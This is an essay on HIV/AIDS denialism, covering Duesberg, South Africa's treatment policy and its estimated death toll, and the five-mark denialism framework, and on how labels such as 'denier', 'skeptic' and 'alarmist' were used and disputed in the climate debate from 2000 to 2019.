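HIV is a retrovirus, a virus that copies its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. In April 1984 the US health secretary announced that researchers had found the probable cause of AIDS, but nobody yet knew how the virus destroyed the immune system or why this took years. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, came to think that HIV did not destroy the immune system. He had helped discover cancer genes in viruses, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1986.

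*Retroviruses as carcinogens and pathogens* (Duesberg, 1987) is mostly about cancer. Duesberg argued that retroviruses are common in healthy animals and people, and that an infected cell has about a one in a hundred billion chance of turning cancerous, so infection can't be enough to cause the disease. In a passage quoted in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* (Smith, 2024), he also wrote that HIV was not sufficient to cause AIDS, and that the only evidence that it was even necessary was its presence in latent form. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug used against HIV.

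Most researchers ignored Duesberg, but in 1988 the journal Science printed an exchange between him and three defenders of the HIV theory, including Robert Gallo, one of the virus's discoverers. That year a panel of the US Institute of Medicine called the evidence for the theory "scientifically conclusive". In 1994 the journalist Jon Cohen spent three months reporting on the controversy for Science. According to Smith, Cohen found that most AIDS researchers thought Duesberg was exploiting uncertainty about *how* HIV causes AIDS to dismiss a large body of evidence *that* it does. They were right to separate the two questions, because doctors knew that smoking causes lung cancer long before anyone could explain what it does to a cell.

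Several independent kinds of evidence established that HIV causes AIDS. *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* (Karetnikov, 2015) lists the statistical evidence: researchers can find HIV in all AIDS patients, high levels of the virus predict who will become ill, and untreated people with HIV die at much higher rates than people without it. Contaminated clotting products also created a natural experiment by infecting some people with haemophilia and not others. Death rates rose steeply only among those with the virus, and recreational drugs could hardly explain that difference.

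Duesberg's most insistent demand was that HIV satisfy Koch's postulates, a nineteenth-century set of tests for whether a microbe causes a disease. One of these requires giving the microbe to a healthy host and seeing whether the disease follows. No ethical researcher would do this to a person, but accidental infections met his demand when laboratory workers caught HIV and a dentist passed it to patients, most of whom had no other known risk.

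A randomised trial then showed that AZT reduced transmission of HIV from mother to child, and in the mid-1990s combinations of drugs began to keep people with AIDS alive. These drugs attack HIV, so they should not have helped if HIV were harmless, and they should have made matters worse if Duesberg was right about AZT.

### South African policy and its cost

In October 1999 Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's new president, said that AZT was toxic and that his government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and in May 2000 he convened a panel to discuss the question that included both Duesberg and mainstream AIDS scientists. *HIV Denial in the Internet Era* (Smith and Novella, 2007) quotes him comparing the dissidents to heretics who would once have been burned at the stake.

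Scientists answered with the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed it before the international AIDS conference in Durban that July. The organisers asked scientists employed by commercial companies not to sign, presumably because they expected the dissidents to say that drug money had influenced the signatories.

Mbeki agreed later in 2000 to step back from the debate, but his government's policy changed little. The government restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug that a mother and her baby each need to take only once, even though its maker had offered to supply it free for five years. In 2002 it obstructed a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal from the Global Fund, an international fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, promoted garlic, beetroot and lemon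 juice.

Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, calculated what this cost between 2000 and 2005. For each year they took the number of AIDS deaths and multiplied it by the gap between the share of patients the country could feasibly have treated and the share it did treat:

lives lost = AIDS deaths × (feasible coverage − actual coverage)

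They assumed that feasible coverage rose from 5% in 2000 to 50% in 2005. In 2005 there were 320,000 deaths and actual coverage was 23%, a shortfall of 27 percentage points, so the number of lives lost that year was 320,000 × 0.27, or 86,400. The total for the six years was 334,300. A "life lost" is a death that treatment would have postponed by an average of 6.7 years, so the total is equivalent to about 2.2 million years of life. A similar calculation for nevirapine found that about 35,500 babies were needlessly infected with HIV.

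The total depends on how much treatment was feasible. If treatment could have reached only 40% by 2005, the total falls to 226,800, and if it could have reached 70%, it rises to 503,300. Chigwedere and colleagues called their 50% conservative because neighbouring Botswana reached 85% and Namibia 71%. But they also attribute the entire gap between feasible and actual treatment to decisions by the country's leaders, when weak clinics and staff shortages may have accounted for some of it. The political scientist Anthony Butler has argued that South African AIDS policy can be explained without appealing to irrational leaders. Chigwedere and colleagues reply that the government turned away free drugs and money already awarded. Their reply is strong for babies, since a single dose is easy to give, but less complete for adults, who need clinics for life.

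Nicoli Nattrass of the University of Cape Town had earlier estimated how many deaths would have been avoided if the whole country had matched the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy. Her figure was 343,000 between 1999 and 2007, according to *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* on the campaign site AIDSTruth. The two totals are close partly by luck, since they cover different periods, and the Western Cape is richer than most provinces. Still, two methods with different weaknesses both put the toll in the hundreds of thousands.

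### The five marks

The standard account of denialism came from two American brothers, Chris Hoofnagle, a lawyer, and Mark Hoofnagle, a physiologist. In February 2007, *Denialists' Deck of Cards* (Hoofnagle, 2007) mocked the arguments that libertarian policy groups used against consumer protection and listed five tactics: conspiracy, selectivity, the fake expert, impossible expectations and metaphor. At the end of April, *What is Denialism?* (Hoofnagle and Hoofnagle, 2007) set out the general framework, with "general fallacies of logic" in place of metaphor. It defined denialism as the use of rhetorical tactics to give the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none.

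Two public health researchers, Diethelm and McKee (2009), brought the list into the medical literature in *Denialism*, using mainly examples from the tobacco industry. They described denialism as a process that uses "some or all" of the five elements in a concerted way to reject something on which scientists agree. They cited Mbeki as proof that the results can be fatal.

All five marks are easy to find in the AIDS dispute. Dissidents said nearly every specialist disagreed with them because of a conspiracy funded by drug companies. Smith and Novella describe how a spokesman for Matthias Rath refused an interview with the journal Nature Medicine because it was "funded to the hilt with drug money", even though Rath himself sold vitamins as an AIDS treatment. But an honest dissenter can also ask who pays for research, and Diethelm and McKee grant that conspiracies do occur and that many African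 Americans distrusted AIDS science because of genuine concerns about racism. Such suspicion becomes unreasonable when the supposed conspiracy has to include everyone who disagrees.

The term *fake experts* fits Duesberg's followers better than Duesberg himself. Dissidents circulated a list of scientists and other professionals who wanted the HIV theory reappraised, and many of the signatories had no qualifications in virology, epidemiology or even basic biology. Duesberg was plainly an expert on retroviruses, although Hehlmann (2026) acknowledges in an admiring obituary, *Prof. Peter Duesberg*, that he never did experimental work on AIDS. Diethelm and McKee define fake experts as people who claim expertise but whose views are "entirely inconsistent with established knowledge". By that definition, any expert who rejects the consensus outright is fake, so the test can't help anyone find out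 whether such an expert might be right.

Selective use of evidence was common in the dispute. Mark Hoofnagle gives an example in 2007 blog posts, which Bear Market Economics' *The Problem of Science Denialists* (2012) reproduces. Dissidents used the quarrel over whether Gallo had taken credit for a virus that Luc Montagnier's French team found first to suggest that nobody had properly identified HIV. Anyone who challenges a theory starts with the cases that fit it badly, but honest dissenters differ from denialists in how they respond when shown the cases that fit it well.

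Smith and Novella think the most telling sign of denialism is the demand for ever more evidence, and the AIDS case supports them. In the 1980s dissidents argued that AIDS drugs did not prolong survival much. When new drug combinations prolonged it substantially in the 1990s, the dissidents stopped accepting survival as a test. Christine Maggiore, an HIV-positive campaigner who founded a dissident group, wrote that none of more than 100,000 published papers had shown that HIV can cause AIDS. But in 1987 it was reasonable to ask how HIV caused the disease. That question became an impossible demand only because better evidence arrived and the people asking ignored it, so an observer has to follow a dissenter for years to recognize this sign.

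As for faulty logic, the dissidents mostly assumed that if HIV did not cause AIDS, their own theory must be right. That theory blamed drugs in rich countries but malnutrition and poor sanitation in Africa. People who are right commit fallacies too, so faulty logic alone does little to identify denialists.

The critic Andy West objects in *The Denialism Frame* (West, 2016) that the scheme is "inadequately testable". He has a point, because Diethelm and McKee don't say how many marks are enough, how often each must appear, or how often defenders of a consensus show them too. The Hoofnagles later added a postscript on how scientists had adopted and tested the framework, which has been used in campaigns against anti-vaccine rhetoric. Teaching people to recognise a bad argument is useful, but it doesn't establish that the marks separate denialists from honest dissenters. In practice, that distinction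 depends mostly on the consensus. The marks describe how people argue against a settled finding, and somebody has to establish first, by other means, that the finding is settled.

### Objections to the word

An accusation of denial shifts attention from the evidence to the person. The philosopher Edward Skidelsky has complained that it suggests either deliberate dishonesty or self-deception. Diethelm and McKee list denialists' motives as greed, ideology or faith, and eccentricity, which leaves out the person who weighed the evidence and got it wrong. Mark Hoofnagle was more careful, writing that falling for denialist arguments does not make someone a denialist and that the word "isn't about name-calling". But the same series of posts describes conspiracy theories as the sign of "a truly weak mind" and many denialists as morally bankrupt.

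Duesberg is hard to fit into any account of denialism based on motive. Hehlmann, a friend who worked with him for years, portrays a man who questioned everything he found inconclusive, including the importance of his own cancer genes, and who may have lost a Nobel Prize by doing so. Hehlmann is hardly neutral, and Duesberg's sincerity did not help the patients who went without drugs. But if the portrait is roughly accurate, Duesberg believed there was a real debate and was not using tactics to fake one. Calling him a denialist in the Hoofnagles' sense requires a judgment about his motives, which is not needed to call him dangerously wrong.

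The psychologist Kalichman (2015), in *Commentary on "Questioning the HIV–AIDS Hypothesis"*, lists the Holocaust among established facts, alongside the shape of the Earth and the cause of AIDS. Gallo and other scientists have defended the comparison because both kinds of denial contradict an immense body of research. The comparison is fair as a point about evidence, but listeners also hear a moral comparison, which a writer can't easily prevent even if they don't intend it. According to Wilson, in *Is it wrong to call AIDS denialists "AIDS denialists"?*, the people concerned preferred "sceptics", "rethinkers" or "dissidents", and some put the label on a par with racial slurs. Their preferred names are loaded too, since "dissident" associates a person with people who defied the Soviet Union. Diethelm and McKee count it as a fallacy when smokers' groups call tobacco campaigners Nazis because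 Hitler opposed smoking. Their own comparison with Holocaust denial concerns the strength of the evidence, so it isn't the same fallacy, but it draws on some of the same associations.

People can also turn the word on minorities who may be right, or whose disagreement isn't about a finding. Mark Hoofnagle's first list of examples included Holocaust denial, AIDS denialism and global warming, but also opposition to animal testing. Opponents of animal testing sometimes make false claims about its usefulness, but many think it is wrong, and no experiment could refute that. Hoofnagle distinguished denialists from scientists who overturn a theory by whether they have data. This test works well in hindsight, but during a dispute the two sides usually disagree about whether the dissenters have any.

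### Whether to debate a settled question

Defenders of the label reply that treating denialists as ordinary opponents misleads people too. A debate with one speaker on each side suggests that experts are evenly divided. Denialists can also invent claims faster than anyone can check them, which is why Mark Hoofnagle refused to argue with "cranks". Diethelm and McKee add that debate brings out the truth only if both sides consider all the evidence and accept the rules of logic. If one side won't, they recommend publicly exposing its tactics, though they think it would be wrong to deny denialists a voice.

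Mbeki's panel is the best evidence for this reply. He presented it as open inquiry, but it made a settled question seem doubtful while his government was withholding drugs. In that situation, the demand for more discussion led to deaths, and the scientists at Durban were right to answer by stating the consensus.

Smith and Novella think excluding HIV denial from public forums is justified, but admit that it fuels the deniers' claims of oppression. Smith later found that a 2021 book by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cited scientists' refusals to debate Duesberg and his allies as a sign that the scientists had something to hide. The journal Frontiers in Public Health tried both debate and exclusion. It published an article on AIDS dissent in 2014, received complaints within days, relabelled the article as opinion and invited critical commentaries, including Kalichman's. Five years later it withdrew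 the article anyway, in a notice titled *Retraction* (2019).

The reply justifies refusing a staged debate on whether HIV causes AIDS, because the evidence had already answered that question. People often use it to justify more than that, but it doesn't help decide whether some other question has been answered. AIDS researchers earned their reputation by producing evidence, and someone who uses the label to avoid showing evidence is relying on that reputation.

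### What ended the dispute's influence

Evidence alone did not end HIV denial. Smith writes that by the late 1990s researchers expected it to fade away, but that its greatest political success came later.

The first big change in South Africa came in 2002, when the Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift its restrictions on nevirapine after the Treatment Action Campaign, an activist group, sued. The ruling did not depend on persuading Mbeki. Chigwedere and colleagues estimate that fewer than 3% of the pregnant women who needed preventive drugs received them before 2003, and that almost 30% did by 2005. The cabinet approved a national treatment programme in 2003, under heavy pressure from activists and from within the governing party. Mbeki resigned in September 2008 (Health24, 2008) after losing a power struggle that had little to do with AIDS. Barbara Hogan, the next health minister,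 declared the era of denialism over.

Treatment results probably made the change permanent. *HIV treatment in South Africa has had "astounding" benefits*, from aidsmap, describes a model in which people who started therapy between 2004 and 2011 gained 11 to 13 years of life each. Those gains came too late to explain the court's order, but a later government that wanted to stop treatment would have had to take the drugs away from people who were visibly surviving because of them. Smith attributes much of the change in the United States to the public reaction when Maggiore's three-year-old daughter died of AIDS-related pneumonia in 2005, followed by Maggiore's own death in 2008.

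The label's role is less clear. The Hoofnagles published their five marks of denialism five years after the court's decision, and Diethelm and McKee's article appeared after Mbeki had left office, so the framework can't have changed his policy. Edwin Cameron, a South African judge who has HIV, had used the word earlier in public attacks on the government's position, and it may have helped to rally opponents and make Mbeki's views embarrassing abroad. But neither the court's order nor the party's change of leader required anyone in the government to accept that the word applied to them.

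The belief persisted after it stopped influencing policy. Smith describes a revival since 2020 involving popular podcasts and new editions of old books, and reports that nobody has yet validated a method for countering HIV denial.

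## Denier, skeptic and alarmist in the climate debate, 2000 to 2019

Climate scientists, like AIDS researchers, had an established finding that some people refused to accept. The Earth is warming, mainly because of the greenhouse gases that people emit. The evidence for this is overwhelming, so *denier* can accurately describe someone who rejects it, whatever else the word conveys. But people also disagree about how much warming to expect, how much harm it will do and whether to tax petrol or build nuclear power stations. Between 2000 and 2019, the labels spread from the settled question to these others.

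In 2004 the German climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf divided climate skeptics into three groups. Trend skeptics doubt that the world is warming, attribution skeptics say the warming is natural, and impact skeptics expect it to do little harm. Trend skeptics already had very little evidence on their side in 2004, and attribution skeptics now have very little too. Impact skeptics are harder to judge as a group, because some contradict well-supported findings and others mainly disagree about costs.

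*Lukewarmers* accept that people are warming the planet but expect the warming to be mild. Their dispute is over climate sensitivity, which is how much the temperature would eventually rise if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. A reader gave a typical lukewarm calculation in a comment under *The List Goes On ... and On ... and On*, a 2012 Yale Climate Connections article about climate labels. Doubling carbon dioxide directly warms the planet by about 1.2°C, and feedbacks add to this. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. A common estimate was that feedbacks add 1.8°C, for a total of 3°C, but the reader thought they add only 0.6°C, for a total of 1.8°C. People had called the reader a denier for this, and the reader asked whether someone who expects 86°F tomorrow when the forecast is 88°F is a denier.

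The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put the likely range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2–4.5°C in 2007, 1.5–4.5°C in 2013 and 2.5–4°C in 2021. An estimate of 1.8°C was just below the likely range in 2012, inside it in 2013 and well below it in 2021. Someone could have moved in and out of the mainstream while holding the same estimate throughout.

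### How each side named the other

*Skeptic* came into use before *denier*. By the mid-1990s journalists were using it for a small group of scientists who publicly disputed global warming, and in 1995 the reporter Ross Gelbspan accused industry of enlisting these skeptics in a "campaign of denial". According to E&E News, *climate denier* first appeared in the English-language press in 2003, in a New Statesman article by George Marshall and Mark Lynas, who meant it to offend. The term did offend, and in 2015 the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws, threatened to sue two organisations for saying that it promoted climate denial.

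The word *denier* offended people partly because it recalled Holocaust denial. The Boston Globe columnist Ellen Goodman made the comparison openly in 2007, but many people who used the word said they intended no such comparison. An article on Common Dreams (2009) called *denial* "a precise and concise description" and dismissed the Holocaust objection as contrived. *A Very Particular Pedigree*, from the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution and climate science, answered the objection with a graph of how often *denial* has appeared in English books over two centuries. The graph shows that the word is much older than the Holocaust, but it is little evidence of what people think of when they hear it today. The climate blogger Joe Romm, who lost many relatives in the Holocaust, took the objection more seriously. In ThinkProgress' *Climate science disinformers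 are nothing like Holocaust deniers*, he describes trying to introduce *delayer* and *disinformer* instead, and finding how hard it is to coin a term.

Some scholars preferred *contrarian*. Boykoff (2016), in *Consensus and Contrarianism on Climate Change*, calls it the most accurate and least inflammatory word for people whose objections are ideological. A 2020 *Addendum* to a study of media coverage also uses *contrarian*, on the grounds that it is not negatively charged, although one of the study's three sources of names was a website's "global warming denier database".

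People who accepted global warming were called *alarmists*, *warmists* and *believers*. Yale Climate Connections traces *alarmist* to Edmund Burke, who in 1793 urged people to be "vigorous alarmists" about the French Revolution. *Warmist* appeared in a New York Times language column in 1989 as a neutral word for someone who accepted the theory of global warming. Both words later became insults. *The Language of Climate Combatants* (Kloor, 2011) quotes the physicist Fred Singer on the "warmistas". Kloor, a journalist, avoided *denier* but had little sympathy for people who complained about it while using words like *warmista*.

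Someone called an *alarmist*, like someone called a *hype-monger*, can ask which claim is exaggerated. *Believer* is harder to answer because it suggests that the person relies on faith. Religious language was applied to both sides. *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press* found newspapers in 2006 reporting that Rupert Murdoch had "seen the light" and that the prime minister, John Howard, was showing signs of recanting his greenhouse skepticism. That year, the industry minister described himself as a greenhouse skeptic, while his party's leader in the state of Victoria denied being one.

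In Discover's *Who's a Skeptic/Denier/Dissenter/Contrarian?*, several journalists explain how they chose what to call people who disputed mainstream climate science. Charles Petit, who reviewed science reporting, tended to write *skeptic* for people who sounded reasonable and *denier* for those who were angry and insulting. His choice therefore depended mostly on a person's manner, not on how much of the evidence they rejected or whether they had a good point. John Fleck of the Albuquerque Journal used none of the labels, because they meant different things to different readers, and described each person's view instead.

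### Convinced and unconvinced researchers

Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) tried to measure each side's expertise in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, published that June in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They sorted 1,372 researchers into two groups. The 903 "convinced by the evidence" had contributed to the IPCC's 2007 report on the physical science or signed statements supporting its main conclusions. The 472 "unconvinced by the evidence" had signed statements or petitions expressing doubt. Three people were in both groups, two of them because they had signed something they did not support.

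The study measured expertise by counting climate publications. About 80% of the unconvinced researchers had fewer than 20, compared with less than 10% of the convinced. Among researchers with at least 20, the convinced averaged 119 publications and the unconvinced 60. Only one of the 50 most published researchers and five of the top 200 were unconvinced. The study's finding that 97–98% of the most active researchers accepted human-caused climate change comes from these counts.

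Critics said the comparison unfairly favored the convinced group, since the IPCC picks productive scientists while anyone can sign a petition. Anderegg and colleagues replied that they got similar results when they counted only people who had signed a statement. Another objection was that journals suppress papers by dissenters, which would lower their publication counts. In response, Anderegg and colleagues pointed to differences in training, which journals can't affect. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% either had no documented doctorate or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of mainstream climate researchers. Journals may still be biased, but this difference makes bias a poor explanation for most of the gap in publication counts. Surveys using other methods also found about 97% agreement among researchers who actively published on climate.

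The study did not address why the unconvinced held their views, but one of its key terms was "climate denier". Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff, who study climate communication, objected in a letter to PNAS. Yale Climate Connections quotes their prediction that indiscriminate use of *skeptic*, *denier* and *contrarian* would "further polarize views on climate change" and reduce media coverage to finger-pointing. They wanted to reserve *contrarian* for people who attack climate science for ideological reasons, often with industry money, and not use it for anyone who only found the science or a proposed policy unconvincing.

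Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, answered that scholars had already established *denialism* as a relevant concept, citing Diethelm and McKee's 2009 article. They also pointed out that their methods and results used only the labels "convinced" and "unconvinced", which they assigned according to what people had signed, whereas O'Neill and Boykoff's definition would have required them to judge people's motives and funding.

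This is a good defence of the study's categories but not of its key term, *denier*. Anderegg and colleagues admitted that their data couldn't distinguish a denier from an honest doubter, so nothing in the study justifies associating all 472 people with the word. Their appeal to earlier scholarship is also weak, as the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet described two years later in the Breakthrough Institute's *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse*. As far as Nisbet could tell, advocates and journalists coined the word, sympathetic scholars adopted it, and advocates and journalists then defended it as established in the scholarly literature.

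The two sides of the exchange agreed more than they seemed to. Anderegg and colleagues refused to call the whole unconvinced group contrarians because blanket labels could "further polarize the discourse", and O'Neill and Boykoff had criticized them in almost the same words. Neither letter included a measurement of whether labels have this effect.

### Deniers in the title of a journal article

Two years later the same quarrel broke out over *Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers*, a paper in Nature Climate Change. Bain, Hornsey and colleagues studied how to persuade people who reject human-caused climate change to support action anyway. In the first study, 155 such people were more willing to act if they thought climate policy would make society more caring or more economically and technologically advanced. In the second, an experiment with 347 people, messages about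 these benefits produced stronger intentions to act than a message about avoiding the risks of climate change.

These findings make the people in the study look much more reasonable than the paper's title did. In *When a Science Journal Uses Loaded Language*, the journalist Kloor (2012) compared the title to that of a public health paper called "Promoting a healthy diet for fatsos". Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, called *denier* unnecessarily inflammatory and a distraction. In *Analyzing people who talk about AGW denialism*, the climatologist Curry (2012) complained that scholars who used the word missed how varied skeptics' views are. She called the paper the green equivalent of the "unabomber billboard". The Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, had put up that billboard a month earlier to liken people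 who believe in global warming to the terrorist Ted Kaczynski.

Paul Bain, the lead author, replied to the critics, and *Please, Call Me a Skeptic, Not a "Denier"* (2012) reprints his reply. He said he had been writing for climate scientists and chose *denier* because it carried a stronger negative stereotype than *skeptic*, and his data would contradict that stereotype. He admitted that he hadn't thought enough about how skeptics would react, called the criticism fair and said he intended to use other labels in future. He wrote "sceptics" in the comments on Curry's post.

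Bain's plan was reasonable if readers finished the paper. But many more people see a title than read the results, and the title used the stereotype without the data against it. Much of the discussion that followed was about one word. The public complaints don't show that the label made anyone less willing to support climate action, since they came mostly from bloggers and scientists who already had firm opinions.

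### What Howarth and Sharman concluded

In 2015, Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman reviewed the academic writing about climate labels in *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*. They concluded that labeling isolates, excludes and dismisses people on all sides, and that scholars were making matters worse by inventing ever finer categories. They recommended studying the motives and reasoning behind people's opinions instead.

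In an article for The Conversation, they argue that labels polarise the debate. The insulting undertones of labels make the debate hostile. Labels also focus on the extremes, which encourages people there to defend their group and leaves no word for the many people who aren't involved. Calling someone a *denier* or *warmist* gives others permission to stop listening, which fixes opinions that might otherwise have changed. Labels also oversimplify complicated views.

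The last of these points is well supported, as the lukewarmer's case illustrates. The others are claims about cause and effect, and Howarth and Sharman rely mostly on other scholars' classifications of opinion and arguments about context. Such evidence can show that the categories are crude and that scholars worry about them, but testing whether being called a denier makes people more stubborn requires observing people, preferably a few hundred, with and without the label.

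One step in their argument may even support the opposite conclusion. They say that people who perceive widespread disagreement among scientists become less certain that climate change is happening and less supportive of policies to address it. That may well be true, but *denier* suggests that the scientists agree. An onlooker who accepts this should see less scientific disagreement than one who hears *skeptic*. *Denier* could therefore inform onlookers while antagonising the people it describes, and a review that treats polarisation as a single outcome can't separate the two effects.

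### What newsrooms decided

In December 2014 the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, a group best known for debunking claims about ghosts and psychics, asked journalists to stop using *skeptic* for people who reject climate science. The New York Times reported that the campaign began with the physicist Mark Boslough, who objected that "these people do not embrace the scientific method". In its letter, the committee acknowledged that some self-described climate skeptics weren't deniers, but said that nearly all deniers falsely called themselves skeptics.

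In September 2015, the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency whose stylebook many newspapers follow, began telling writers to avoid both *skeptics* and *deniers* and to use "climate change doubters" or "those who reject mainstream climate science" instead. The agency explained that scientific skeptics felt others had usurped their name, while people called deniers felt the word evoked Holocaust denial. Its science reporter Seth Borenstein also thought *doubter* was more precise. He pointed out that some critics of climate science accept human-caused warming and doubt only that it is serious, according to *Analysis of recent interview with Seth* (2015), which disagrees with him.

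Reactions to the change were predictable. Anthony Watts, a blogger whom many people called a denier, welcomes it as overdue in the National Association of Scholars' *AP Denies the “Denier” Label*. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, suggested renaming flat-earthers "Sphere-thought-challenged". Romm thought "those who reject mainstream climate science" was fairly good but so clumsy that newspapers would use *doubter* instead. The long phrase describes what people reject rather than their character, but it doesn't fit in a headline. The shorter *doubter* makes a firm rejection sound like hesitation.

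In May 2019 the Guardian replaced *climate sceptic* with *climate science denier* or *climate denier*. Its editor, Katharine Viner, wanted the paper to be scientifically precise and clear. According to the style guide, a sceptic is someone still looking for the truth, whereas most so-called climate sceptics deny overwhelming evidence. At the same time, the paper began to prefer *climate emergency* or *crisis* to *climate change*, which Viner thought sounded too gentle.

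The AP wanted a term that all sides could accept, while The Guardian wanted one that conveyed how strong the evidence was. *Climate science denier* suits The Guardian's purpose better than *denier* because it at least specifies what the person denies. Its accuracy still depends on whom a reporter applies it to, and the word "most" in the style guide's argument means that it does not cover everyone. The Conversation's *Climate sceptic or climate denier*, a response to The Guardian's decision, separates sceptics and agnostics from deniers and divides the deniers into the naive, the conspiracists and the opportunists. The New York Times had no fixed rule in 2015. Its public editor said that the paper increasingly used *denier* for people who challenged established science, but not for those who were "wishy-washy".

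The AP has since also dropped *doubter* and advises reporters to specify what a person disputes, roughly as Fleck was already doing. Scholars remain divided. *Counteracting climate denial*, a 2024 review, acknowledges that people consider *denial* polarising but keeps the term because calling it *scepticism* confuses pseudoscience with real scientific doubt.

### People who took up the label and people who acquired it

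Some people called deniers adopted the label. The Canadian environmentalist Lawrence Solomon started a newspaper series called "The Deniers" in 2006 and turned it into a book of the same name in 2008. The series grew out of a dinner argument with a friend who said that climate science was settled. Solomon challenged him to name three settled areas so that Solomon could look for a credible dissenter in each. Many of the scientists he profiled hated the title. He kept it because he wanted readers to judge the credibility of those who dismissed these scientists as cranks, and he reported that "none of them were deniers".

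This mocked the label effectively but weakened the book's case against the consensus. Richard Littlemore of DeSmogBlog, a site critical of climate skeptics, replied that the scientists mostly disputed details and accepted that the warming was real. One of them, Sami Solanki, publicly reaffirmed that man-made greenhouse gases cause global warming. The newspaper retracted a claim about another, Nigel Weiss, and apologised to him. Solomon was right that the label didn't fit some of these scientists, but that was because they accepted the finding the book questioned.

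The physicist Richard Lindzen preferred *denier* to *skeptic*. According to Yale Climate Connections, he told the BBC in 2010 that *skeptic* should apply only to someone who doubts a "strong presumptive case", and he didn't think there was one for alarm about the climate, so calling himself a skeptic would have conceded too much. He took *denier* to mean only a person who says no, though few listeners would have understood it that way. Steve Milloy, who runs a website attacking what he calls junk science, said he was happy to be a denier, as climatechange.ie's *Climate deniers, you're climate deniers* reports. Myron Ebell, who worked on Donald Trump's transition team for the Environmental Protection Agency, still found the word offensive in 2017 and told a panel that people meant it to be, according to Scientific American's *Climate Deniers, You're Climate Deniers*.

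Some people were called deniers even though they did not dispute the science. The Breakthrough Institute's *Demons Under Every Rock* complains that activists extended *denier* to lukewarmers and then, in 2015, to anyone who failed to oppose the Keystone oil pipeline. That December the historian Naomi Oreskes used the phrase "new, strange form of denial" for the view that renewable energy can't meet the world's needs without a large expansion of nuclear power. James Hansen, the climate scientist who warned the US Congress about global warming in 1988, held that view. The Breakthrough Institute favours nuclear power and so has a motive to complain, but Hansen does not seem to have been denying any established finding.

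A sociological theory makes such extensions possible by distinguishing three kinds of denial. Literal denial rejects the facts, interpretive denial accepts the facts but not what they mean, and implicatory denial accepts both but not their moral or political consequences. Implicatory denial does occur, since many people agree that climate change is a disaster and carry on as before. But what follows from the facts depends on values and on the costs of different policies. If rejecting somebody's preferred policy counts as denial, people can be called deniers without disputing any established finding, although listeners will still assume that they dispute one.

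### Doomism

By the late 2010s some climate scientists were also labelling people on their own side they thought too pessimistic. In July 2017 the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth", a magazine article about the worst that warming might do. The climate scientist Michael Mann and two co-authors responded in the Washington Post that doomsday scenarios were as harmful as denial. Mann popularised the word *doomism*, and in his 2021 book *The New Climate War* he called it arguably a greater threat to climate action than outright denial, reasoning that people who think it is too late have no reason to cut emissions.

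*Doomism* combines a claim about the climate, that it is too late to act, with a claim about human behaviour. The climate claim is false in the sense that matters most for policy, since every tonne of carbon dioxide that people don't emit means less warming. But the label is also applied to people who don't make that claim. The British academic Jem Bendell, who argued in 2018 that social collapse was inevitable in the near term, fits the description reasonably well. Wallace-Wells never said that action was pointless. He wanted to frighten readers into acting, and critics could fairly accuse him of exaggeration for dwelling on unlikely outcomes.

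Gloomy forecasts may paralyse some readers and not others, and the label doesn't help anyone find out which. Skeptics had called Mann an alarmist for years, and he was now making a related complaint about others. He had much better evidence about the climate than his critics did, but the same difficulty showing that his targets' words did the harm he attributed to them.

### The labels beside the polls

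As *denier* became common, people should have moved closer to agreeing on the evidence if labels settle disagreements, or further apart if labels entrench them. The table compares the words with the IPCC's confidence that people caused most of the recent warming, and with the share of Americans in each party who told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap analysed the polls for 2001 and 2010.

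| Year | Labels in use | IPCC's latest judgement | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Mostly *skeptic* | Likely | 49% | 60% |
| 2010 | *Skeptic* and *denier*, with disputes over both | Very likely (2007) | 29% | 70% |
| 2018 | *Denier* widespread; AP avoids it | Extremely likely (2013) | 34% | 82% |

As the experts became more confident, the gap between the parties grew from 11 points to 41 and then to 48, so neither the evidence nor the vocabulary brought the parties together. Republicans and Democrats had held similar views in the mid-1990s and began to separate around the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. If E&E News is right that *climate denier* reached the press only in 2003, the phrase can't have started the division.

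The evidence after 2010 gives less support to the idea that the label widened the partisan gap. Americans' belief in global warming fell sharply in the years before 2011, but Smith and Leiserowitz note that it rose by 7 percentage points in a 2011 survey. Slightly more Republicans accepted that the effects had begun in 2018 than in 2010, despite hearing the word *denier* for another eight years. The gap still widened, but only because of changes among Democrats, whom hardly anyone was calling deniers.

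None of this shows what the labels caused. The steepest decline among Republicans, between 2001 and 2010, coincided with Al Gore's film about climate change, a recession, a fight in Congress over limiting emissions and a well-funded campaign to cast doubt on the science. American parties were also moving apart on many issues where nobody was called a denier. And the division may have led to the labels, since people who are already angry with each other look for harsher names. The labels might have made the division a little worse, or even a little better, without the effect showing up in a national poll.

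Who deserves the label also depends on the date. The historian Spencer Weart argued in 2011 that "at some point" the doubters stopped being skeptics and became deniers. In 2001 the IPCC's "likely" meant a probability above 66%, which left room for an informed person to doubt that people had caused most of the warming. By 2013 its wording was "extremely likely", meaning more than 95%, which left almost no room for that doubt. So one would expect some growth in the use of *denier* even without polarisation, if speakers were responding to better evidence.

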